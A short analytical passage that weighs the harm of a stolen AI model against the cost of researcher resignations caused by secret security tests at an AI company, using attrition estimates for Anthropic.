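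The harm a theft would do matters most, and a company and a government would probably weigh it differently. If a stolen model helped someone build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would be a loss to OpenAI but hardly to the United States. A government might therefore accept dozens of resignations to remove a small risk of theft, while the company that had to replace those researchers would not.

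Resignations might also come all at once. If the tests stayed secret for five years and caused no departures, the total gain would equal the cost of 45 resignations. A newspaper report that then prompted 45 people to leave in a month would cancel that gain, and replacing 45 experienced researchers at once would be much harder than replacing nine a year.

A slower loss could be hard to detect. At the rate that SignalFire's figures imply for Anthropic, about 53 of the 500 employees would leave in an ordinary year. Chance could move that number up or down by about 13, so nine extra resignations would not stand out. The company could ask people why they were leaving, but those who had resigned because of the tests might not trust it enough to say so.
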